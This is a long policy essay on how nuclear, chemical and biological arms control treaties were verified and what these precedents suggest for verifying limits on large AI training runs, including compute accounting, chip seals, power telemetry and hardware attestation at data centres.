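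Accounting works far better for items that an inspector can count and identify, such as fuel assemblies, than for powders and liquids. The IAEA calls the first kind of material "item form" and the second "bulk". If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors relying on the annual balance, with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 95% chance of noticing a theft only if about 260 kg went missing, enough for more than thirty bombs by the agency's estimate. At such plants the agency therefore also needs frequent partial balances, seals and cameras.

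Iraq exposed a different weakness, which was that the inspectors' accounts covered only declared material. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and found nothing missing. Their accounts of the declared material were sound, but Iraq was also enriching uranium with undeclared equipment, some of it at the same research centre they visited. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors wherever they wanted to go. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

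The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its manufacture of enrichment equipment and much of its nuclear research. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of enriched uranium, which may remain for years after the equipment has gone. But each state decides whether to sign, and by 2023 the protocol was in force in about 140 states.

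Robichaud finds this history encouraging because a weak regime became stronger after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discoveries in Iraq. But the improvement took almost thirty years. It took the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme to bring about the Additional Protocol, and the programme was discovered only because Iraq lost a war over something else.

### From satellites to inspectors

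The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when nuclear weapons were central to both countries' defence. By then, each side could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the other. Building more missiles would not change that, so capping them made neither side much less secure.

The superpowers could also check compliance with arms limits without on-site inspections. They relied on national technical means, the satellites and other methods by which a state monitors another without its cooperation. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Negotiators based the limits on what satellites could see, so they counted missile silos and submarine launch tubes but not stored missiles or warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, which the 1972 agreement did not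 forbid, and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on the number of AI chips could fail in a similar way if developers learned to get much more out of each chip.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors only in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspectors confirmed the initial stocks, watched the destruction and made short-notice visits to former bases. For 13 years, up to thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in central Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah.

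The factory at Votkinsk still made a missile that the treaty permitted but that looked partly like a banned one. Inspectors had no right to enter the workshops. Instead, they measured vehicles leaving the gate and X-rayed part of any missile large enough to be a banned one. These checks showed whether banned missiles were leaving the factory and revealed little else.

The Reagan administration demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union accepted in 1987, the administration withdrew the demand because American intelligence agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. A government may be more willing to demand intrusive inspections when it expects the other side to refuse.

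START, signed in 1991, cut long-range weapons and added more kinds of inspection. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, gave each missile an identifying number, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and their hosts removed its nose cone. Covers hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them. Inspectors could also use a radiation detector to check objects that the hosts said were not nuclear weapons.

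These procedures came decades after the weapons, so the weapons' high strategic value did not rule out intrusive inspection. Inspections still depended on political relations. The two sides stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it said it would respect the numerical limits. The INF Treaty had ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

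New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without inspections, but President Trump called for a new and modernised treaty. A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads each missile carries, which inspectors could check under the treaty. The United States also wants China in any new deal, while China objects that its arsenal is much smaller. That dispute resembles the one over AI, in which the state that is behind fears that a limit would keep it behind.

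### A working monitor without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, had better technical preparation than any of these agreements, partly because of the Group of Scientific Experts. The treaty's monitoring network now has about 300 working stations and laboratories worldwide, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

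The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test again.

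Governments' positions on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty depended partly on how much they needed further tests. The United States had carried out more than a thousand and planned to maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, while India had carried out only one. India refused to sign and tested again in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. Yet the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, which shows that even a government with little use for more tests may be unwilling to give up the option.

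Since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon, so the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may have strengthened a habit of restraint even without legal force. However, inspectors cannot be sent to suspected test sites until the treaty is in force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a small secret test in June 2020. The treaty's organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. China denied the charge, and the argument ended with each side repeating its claim. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked for inspectors to search the site soon after the event.

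A treaty on AI would not have to copy the rule about 44 states. An agreement among the few countries able to carry out the largest training runs could take effect without waiting for countries that have no large data centres.

### Uranium and chips

People who draw on this history for AI usually start with nuclear material. Robichaud notes that the nuclear regime works because bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only certain plants can make, and he thinks computing power is the most likely equivalent for AI. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because inspectors can count them and avoid the errors that come with measuring powders and liquids at a reprocessing plant.

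AI chips resemble nuclear material less once they are used. Enriching uranium changes it and leaves traces on the equipment, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs is also fairly stable, since physics sets a lower bound. No such bound is known for AI, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs, so a "significant quantity" of compute would need constant revision. Inspections would also have to be frequent. An inspector who visited once a year, as the IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium might suggest, would have only about a one in four chance of arriving during an 87-day training run.

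*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear monitoring relies on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat and judge by objective standards, while nothing comparable can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious problem for any treaty that requires AI to be safe, but much less of a problem for one that limits chips or electricity, which inspectors can measure. The superpowers likewise capped launchers without trying to measure the danger of a war.

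Zaidi and Dafoe think the nuclear case is worth studying, but they list many ways in which AI differs. Private companies build most AI, while states controlled the early nuclear programmes. AI also has far greater economic uses. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was based on the idea that an activity is easier to police if only an international body may carry it out. That idea would still work for AI in principle, but applying it to large data centres would mean taking over some of the most valuable private property in the world.

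But private ownership need not prevent inspection. Companies run many nuclear power stations, and their governments require them to keep records and admit IAEA inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists similarities between the two fields, including the need to restrict both companies and governments, protect secrets, and track equipment with civilian uses across a whole country. It predicts that states will accept only less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they give AI security a low priority. AI has since been on the agenda at presidential summits, but neither the United States nor China has accepted burdensome inspections.

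The most important difference may be what each side hopes to gain. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious point at which further advances stop adding much value. The missile limits of 1972 came after both superpowers could reliably retaliate. A government that believes a lead in AI will keep growing is closer to Truman's position in 1946, and Bessent's insistence on keeping the American lead suggests that his government thinks this way. The comparison isn't exact, because China already has advanced models and the United States has no monopoly. If both countries came to believe that neither could win a lasting lead, or that a badly controlled system threatened them equally, the later nuclear agreements would be the better guide.

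### The debate over an IAEA for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, that could inspect systems and require audits. Robichaud doubts that the model fits. The IAEA can do its work because experts agree on what a safe reactor looks like and which activities could lead to a bomb, but there is no such agreement about AI. The agency also looks for military use of civilian technology, whereas a purely civilian AI system might be dangerous too.

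*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, defends drawing lessons from nuclear arms control. It treats the missile talks as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake, and the Baruch Plan as a warning that states are reluctant to give up sovereignty. The missile talks do show that cooperation is possible, but they began after an arms race of more than twenty years, which the world was lucky to get through without a nuclear war.

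In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately, whereas critics often reject the whole institution as a model. She rates a version of the agency's database of public information for AI as highly feasible. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the results against what states have declared. Independent researchers could build an AI equivalent without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible. She gives a low rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting, because no international body has the authority to demand it.

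The tools that Krawec finds easiest to adopt are therefore the ones that least resemble inspection, but they would still be useful. Future inspectors could compare a government's declaration with a public record of chip shipments and construction projects, and the IAEA relies on this kind of cross-checking.

Copying the IAEA for AI would raise a problem because the agency was not designed to restrain the leading powers. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, it checks only facilities that the governments have voluntarily offered for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's findings for that year concern "selected facilities" in those countries. A body with the same powers over AI could inspect most of the world and leave out the two countries whose training runs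 matter most. The missile treaties are a better precedent for limiting the United States and China because each side inspected the other under the same rules.

The IAEA may be a better guide to controlling AI elsewhere. From 1974, nuclear exporters agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards. The United States could attach similar conditions to advanced chips, and many buyers would have little choice but to accept them because few firms can make such chips. The conditions would not bind the United States, and they would affect China less as it made more of its own chips.

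## Why chemical weapons got inspections and biological weapons did not

The nuclear industry, which the IAEA inspects, has few sites, and most are separate from other industry. Factories that could make nerve gas and laboratories that could grow anthrax are scattered through the ordinary economy, as data centres are, so the treaties against chemical and biological weapons may be closer guides to AI than nuclear safeguards are. Governments banned both but agreed to inspections only for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a support unit of a few people in Geneva and no inspectors.

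### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether weapons and civilian products come from the same production process, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. A battleship is much easier to identify as military than a vat of microbes. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

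The other property is integration, meaning how deeply a technology is embedded in the wider economy and armed forces. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn about the army's other drones and the power systems in commercial ones. An inspector at a nuclear plant would learn much less about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider danger to their security. Low distinguishability and high integration therefore both worsen the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors need more access and that access can do more harm.

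Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. They found 24 and split some into periods because their properties changed over time, for a total of 29 cases.

| Properties | Prediction | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, little integrated | Best prospects for a deal | 2 | Missile limits of the 1970s; ban on nuclear weapons in orbit |
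| Hard to distinguish, little integrated | Deals possible with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | 6 | Nuclear safeguards; Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Easy to distinguish, highly integrated | Deals possible if states use their own intelligence or restrict inspectors | 16 | Naval treaties; limits on tanks and aircraft in Europe |
| Hard to distinguish, highly integrated | A "dead zone" with almost no prospects | 5 | No limits on cyber weapons or anti-satellite weapons |

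The outcomes mostly match the predictions. Among the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a treaty, and that treaty has no means of verification. But Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves, on a scale with only two values, and a few of the cases are weak evidence. Hypersonic missiles, for example, have no treaty, but states had other reasons not to want one.

The best evidence for this argument comes from technologies that changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The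 United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Satellites, however, became harder to distinguish from weapons, since a spacecraft that could dock with another to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Other things changed too, including the nuclear balance, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of technology.

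### How the chemical convention works

According to OTA, the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, neither the equipment nor the ingredients at a chemical plant reliably distinguish legitimate from illicit production. The convention deals with this partly through a broad ban that treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) applies this rule to epibatidine, a frog toxin that five European governments say killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

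Inspectors can't look for every poison, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies must report. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes Schedule 1 as chemicals used almost exclusively as weapons or to make them. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals that also have civilian uses, and industry makes those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. A fourth group covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because many of those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

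| Group | Example | Plant must declare if its yearly amount exceeds | Routine inspections if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for an ordinary laboratory | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a war gas | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
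| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some riskier types | 200 tonnes |

A company sends its declaration to its government, which passes it to the OPCW. In Britain this happens through a secure online database, as the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* explains. The OPCW then chooses plants to visit. Inspectors give a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They give a Schedule 3 plant at least 120 hours' notice and may stay for up to a day. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, taking samples if necessary.

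When the convention had 191 members, more than 80 had plants open to such visits and the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, according to Diplomat Magazine. Coverage is thin in countries with large industries. For Schedule 3 plants and those making other organic chemicals, a country can receive at most three visits a year plus 5% of its number of declared plants, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants could receive eight visits a year, while one with 1,000 could receive 20, so each of its plants would be inspected on average once every 50 years. The visits may still deter a company from using a declared plant for weapons, because nobody knows which plant will be inspected next.

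Routine visits cover only declared sites, but the convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. Within 36 hours of the team's arrival there, the state must bring it to the edge of the site, where inspectors can begin watching vehicles leave. The state must let them inside within 108 hours of the same arrival, and they then have up to 84 hours to inspect.

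Once inspectors are inside, the host may protect its secrets through managed access. It can lock papers away, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to showing whether listed chemicals are present. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. If the host keeps something hidden, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. A delay of 108 hours before inspectors get in may be tolerable for chemicals, since traces often survive cleaning. An inspection that late would be useless against a company that could delete a forbidden AI model in minutes, unless the chips had already produced records that the company couldn't alter.

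No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing will embarrass them, or that the accused state will retaliate by requesting one against them. The OPCW can't start a challenge inspection itself. In March 2026 its Director-General told members that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, and that no one had submitted a sufficiently substantiated request. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but because no member has used it, there is no record of how well these inspections would work against a host determined to hide something.

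The convention's best-documented success is the destruction of declared stocks. By 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. But Syria left part of its programme out of its declaration and used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

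### How governments and industry prepared for inspections

Formal negotiations on the chemical convention began in 1980. Western governments considered mandatory inspections essential, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Negotiators then had to decide how to inspect thousands of civilian plants without exposing trade secrets or unrelated military work.

Countries tested chemical weapons inspections before they agreed on the rules. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen held trial inspections at their own chemical plants. Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at sensitive military sites and found that simple precautions, such as covering equipment, protected most secrets. These trials did much to shape managed access. The United States had proposed in 1984 to let inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it retreated from that demand in 1991, much as it had in the missile talks once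 the Soviet Union accepted.

Chemical companies were involved early in efforts to ban chemical weapons. They discussed verification with diplomats and scientists at a conference in the mid-1980s, and in 1989 they met with governments in Canberra, where industry backed a ban. The American manufacturers' association helped negotiators with the inspection rules and later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. It also had a commercial reason to want ratification, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined.

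In the appendix to their study, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the chemical industry's attitude toward inspections to its age. Its products are dangerous, so many governments already required companies to report on their plants and admit domestic inspectors. The technology was also mature by the 1990s, so an inspector would have learned little that competitors didn't already know. Companies objected to some early proposals, but government officials persuaded them to accept a regime that protected proprietary information.

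### Why the biological ban began without inspections

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, because a ban on chemical weapons looked much harder to negotiate. The following year President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his advisers thought were of little extra use to a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore saw few reasons for the Soviet Union to cheat. It also knew that the Soviet Union would reject on-site inspections. As a result, the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has no verification system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

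The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's President Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might never have accepted such weak terms if it had judged Soviet intentions more accurately.

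In 1991, members asked government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, called VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, reviews of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and continuous on-site monitoring. It concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, but that some measures, especially in combination, could increase confidence. It did not find that inspectors would reliably catch a hidden weapons programme.

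### The protocol that failed in 2001

Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The chairman's compromise text of 2001 would have required states to declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the text, even if it were redrafted. He said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. At a review conference that December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned, and when it resumed in 2002 it agreed only to annual meetings.

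Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the causes of the failure. Some of these disputes mattered more than others, and different governments cared about different ones.

The risk to American drug companies' trade secrets was real, but it doesn't by itself explain why the United States rejected the chairman's text. Some of the companies' most valuable secrets were living organisms and the methods for growing them, and a sample the size of a drop could reveal both. Companies feared routine visits more than investigations of a specific accusation, because routine visits would affect innocent firms. But Britain, Germany and other European countries also had large drug industries, and their governments were prepared to work with the text. British trial inspections had suggested that managed access could protect trade secrets at pharmaceutical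 sites too.

Biodefence secrecy probably mattered more in Washington. To prepare vaccines and detectors, a government studies the agents an enemy might use, and that work can look much like weapons research. Declaring it may also show an enemy which agents the country can't yet defend against. Few other countries had as much of this work to hide as the United States. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a replica of a Soviet germ bomb and had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. American officials said this work was defensive and legal, but an inspector would have found that hard to confirm from the equipment.

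Export controls divided the members along different lines. Since 1985 the Australia Group, made up mostly of Western countries, has coordinated restrictions on materials and equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, China and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen such restrictions among members, arguing that a state that accepted verification should be able to buy what it needed for medicine and industry. The United States and its allies refused. The dispute was still unresolved when the United States rejected the protocol and left the talks. Because the talks worked by consensus, the dispute might have blocked the protocol even without the American rejection.

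In 2022 the convention's members set up another working group to consider compliance and verification, among other issues. In December 2024 it failed to agree on a package that would have created a body to develop ideas on verification. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He didn't explain how it would work. Daley noted in August 2026 that there was still no standing international verification regime. Members are meant to exchange information each year about laboratories, outbreaks and biodefence, but many don't submit any, and nobody checks what the others send.

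### Was it the technology or the politics?

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, the weapons have only niche military roles, and the civilian industry reaches into much of the economy. Distinguishability and integration alone therefore can't explain why one treaty got inspectors and the other did not. Vaynman and Volpe argue that low military integration mattered more in the chemical case and high civilian integration mattered more in the biological one, because the biotechnology industry was younger, had more secrets and opposed inspections more strongly. That is plausible, but the scores can't be used to predict which kind of integration will matter more, so this pair of treaties is weak evidence for their framework.

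The scores leave out a technical difference that probably did matter. A militarily useful stock of nerve gas weighs tonnes and takes tonnes of ingredients, so it makes sense to inspect plants that handle more than a certain quantity. Biological weapons have no equivalent of the 200-tonne threshold, because a state that can quickly grow a large stock from a vial doesn't need to keep one. With unlimited food and space, a single bacterium that divides every half hour could have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. Checking for missing material, as the IAEA does with plutonium, would also be of little use, since a missing gram of bacteria could be replaced overnight.

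Other evidence favours a political explanation. The Soviet Union rejected inspections of chemical plants for years and then accepted them in 1987, although the chemistry had not changed. European governments could accept the same biological protocol that the American government found intolerable. In 1972, the main obstacle to biological inspections was Soviet secrecy. The industry that would object in the 1990s barely existed, because scientists developed the basic technique of genetic engineering only a year later.

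The technology seems to have limited how much any biological inspection could find, while politics determined whether a partial check was worth its drawbacks. Better trials could help show how much each mattered. Organisers could hide mock weapons work at some chemical and biological plants, send inspectors who don't know which ones, and record how many violations they find and how many secrets they learn. If inspectors did well at chemical plants and badly at biological ones, that would suggest the technology explains the difference. If they did equally well at both and governments still accepted only chemical inspections, politics would be the better explanation. The trials of the 1980s and 1990s mostly tested whether hosts could protect their secrets, rather than whether inspectors could find violations. Internal records of the American decision in 2001 would also help if they showed whether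 officials would have accepted a stronger protocol.

The two treaties offer mixed evidence on whether to set up inspections early. Governments banned biological weapons before the modern biotechnology industry existed but did not set up inspections then, and doing so became harder once companies had secrets to protect. That supports starting early. But the chemical industry accepted inspections in the 1990s, when it was more than a century old. Resistance may be greatest while an industry is young and its methods still give companies an advantage over competitors, and may decline later. In this respect, today's AI developers are much more like the biotechnology companies of the 1990s than the chemical companies, even though some of them have asked for mandatory testing. The chemical precedent also suggests that domestic reporting and inspection can make international inspections easier for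 companies to accept.

### Placing AI in the framework

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. Their forecast treats AI as a single technology, but the prospects for control seem to vary with the particular activity and the rules that might apply to it.

| Activity | Distinguishability | Integration | Likely prospects for a verified limit |
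|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training run | Fairly high if the rule concerns size | Low for the run, often high for the site | Modest to good |
| Small training run | Low | High | Poor |
| Running a model for customers | Low | High | Poor |
| Military use of a commercial model | Very low | High | Very poor |

Outsiders can see the buildings and power supply behind a very large training run, but not whether the resulting model will be used for military or civilian purposes. A ban on military training runs would therefore be as hard to verify as a ban on military fermenters. A limit on the size of training runs could be checked without knowing the model's purpose. Katzke and Futerman go further. They think a project to build superintelligence would fall in the most favourable category, since it would stand out from most civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. They accept that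 distributed training or better algorithms could change this.

Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic about integration, given how companies work now. The companies most likely to attempt superintelligence sell AI to the public, and they may use the same data centres and methods for both. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters apart from machines that run military AI, which would reduce what an inspector could learn about the armed forces but would not protect the company's trade secrets. To protect those, inspectors would need something like managed access, in which chips report how much computing they did but not the details of the model.

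Small training runs are harder to check than large ones because they are less visible. A few hundred chips fit in an ordinary commercial building, and companies, universities and armies all have reasons to train small models. In both respects, small-scale AI training resembles biotechnology. If better algorithms let a small run produce a dangerous model, inspectors would learn as little from counting chips as they would from weighing microbes.

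Few people propose to ban running models for customers, but that work could hide forbidden training in the same building, just as pesticide production could hide nerve gas production. So it could make sense to require large operators to declare their sites even if all the work they declare is lawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires this of plants that make ordinary organic chemicals.

Military use of a commercial model is the hardest case. Often an inspector could detect it only by reading an officer's exchanges with the model, which might also reveal military plans. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach when it banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, since use on a battlefield is comparatively easy to observe.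 Under such a rule, however, other states can respond only after the harm has happened. The Trump–Xi understanding on human involvement in major military operations is also a rule about behaviour, but breaches of it are harder to observe, because outside observers of an attack cannot see whether a person approved it.

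## Checking what declared data centres do

Very large training runs had the best prospects for a verified limit in that comparison. Suppose two rival governments agree that data centre operators must declare any training run that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is illustrative, but a US executive order imposed a similar duty from October 2023 until January 2025, requiring developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

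At a declared site, inspectors would have to establish whether the operator did the work it reported, and whether its chips did anything else. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. An operator could report a large run as a small one, or it could describe the runs it reports correctly but leave one out. They also list testing whether the declared models meet the rules, and finding undeclared data centres, which the next section covers.

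### What one site could do in 90 days

Suppose the site has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that training achieves 40% of that speed. Ninety days last about 7.8 million seconds, so the site could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough for three runs at the threshold, each taking about 29 days. The site has 21.6 million chip-hours in the same period, and one run needs 6.9 million, or 32%. If inspectors can confirm how more than 68% of the chip-hours were used, too few remain for a hidden run above the threshold. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting.

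The result depends on the assumed efficiency. At 60% of top speed, a hidden run would need only 21% of the chip-hours, so inspectors should assume the best efficiency anyone could achieve, not the operator's usual one. The rule also has to specify a numerical format, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Inspectors should add up even small amounts of unexplained time across sites and quarters, because a developer could spread a run over several of them.

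### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors would first check the serial numbers on the operator's list of chips against the machines in the building. They could then seal the servers, so that nobody could remove a chip without leaving a trace, and install cameras to record anyone moving equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those the IAEA uses, and note that data centres already have security cameras. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms.

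These methods are ready to use and show the number, type and location of the chips. They may also expose the layout of the building and its cooling system. But cameras can't show what a chip is computing, and seals would get in the way of repairs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meta that imply about one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example site would have about five failures a day. Some would require a technician to open a sealed server, so inspectors would need a routine for watching repairs and replacing seals.

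At sites that only run models for customers, inspectors could rely on a physical restriction. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections can carry text to customers, but not the volume of updates that chips exchange during a large training run. They think operators could set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The restriction would become less reliable if developers found ways to train with less communication. It also wouldn't suit a site that openly does large training runs.

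If monitoring leaves too much doubt about what a group of chips is doing, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the fallback. It is effective but expensive, and most of the other methods are meant to make it unnecessary.

### Recording what the chips do

The operator would keep a log of every job, including when it ran, on which chips, and with what code and data. Inspectors would compare the log with the declaration, but they would also need evidence that the log was accurate.

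Sensors are the least intrusive source of such evidence. Baker and colleagues propose measuring power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions and looking for a mismatch with the declared work, such as chips drawing more power than the work needs or taking longer than they should. If an operator declares that one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP occupied the whole site for 90 days, the implied speed of the chips is 26% of their maximum. If they actually ran at 40%, they had time for another 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold. The operator may be hiding a run or may just have inefficient software. To tell the difference, inspectors need to know how fast the declared work ought to run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

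Rahman and Tajdari tested whether physical signals can at least distinguish training from other work. They used once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power use, temperature and memory use. Their software classified the work correctly 98.2% of the time across nine chip models. They then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the software to catch it. Against the most difficult disguises that were new to the software, accuracy was between 43% and 87%. Guessing would be right about half the time if training and other work were equally common.

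The result is encouraging for such simple measurements, but the experiments used at most eight chips at once, and the method assumes that the owner can't falsify the readings. A state that controls the building might be able to, unless protected hardware prevents it. Even at 98.2% accuracy, a site that ran 1,000 similar jobs a day would have about 18 of them mislabelled. The labels would therefore be more useful for deciding which jobs to examine than for proving a violation.

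### Evidence from the chip itself

A chip can provide evidence through attestation, which means signing a report about its identity, location or activity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed the report. But the report is only trustworthy if the operator can't change the software that writes it. Secure boot guards against such changes by letting the chip start only with approved system software. A related feature, confidential computing, lets an agreed program work on encrypted data without showing the data to anyone, and then signs the result.

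With these features, a chip could certify that a model came from specific code and data. For the declaration rule, it could report how many operations it had performed without revealing the model. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because inspectors wouldn't have to infer the chip's activity from outside.

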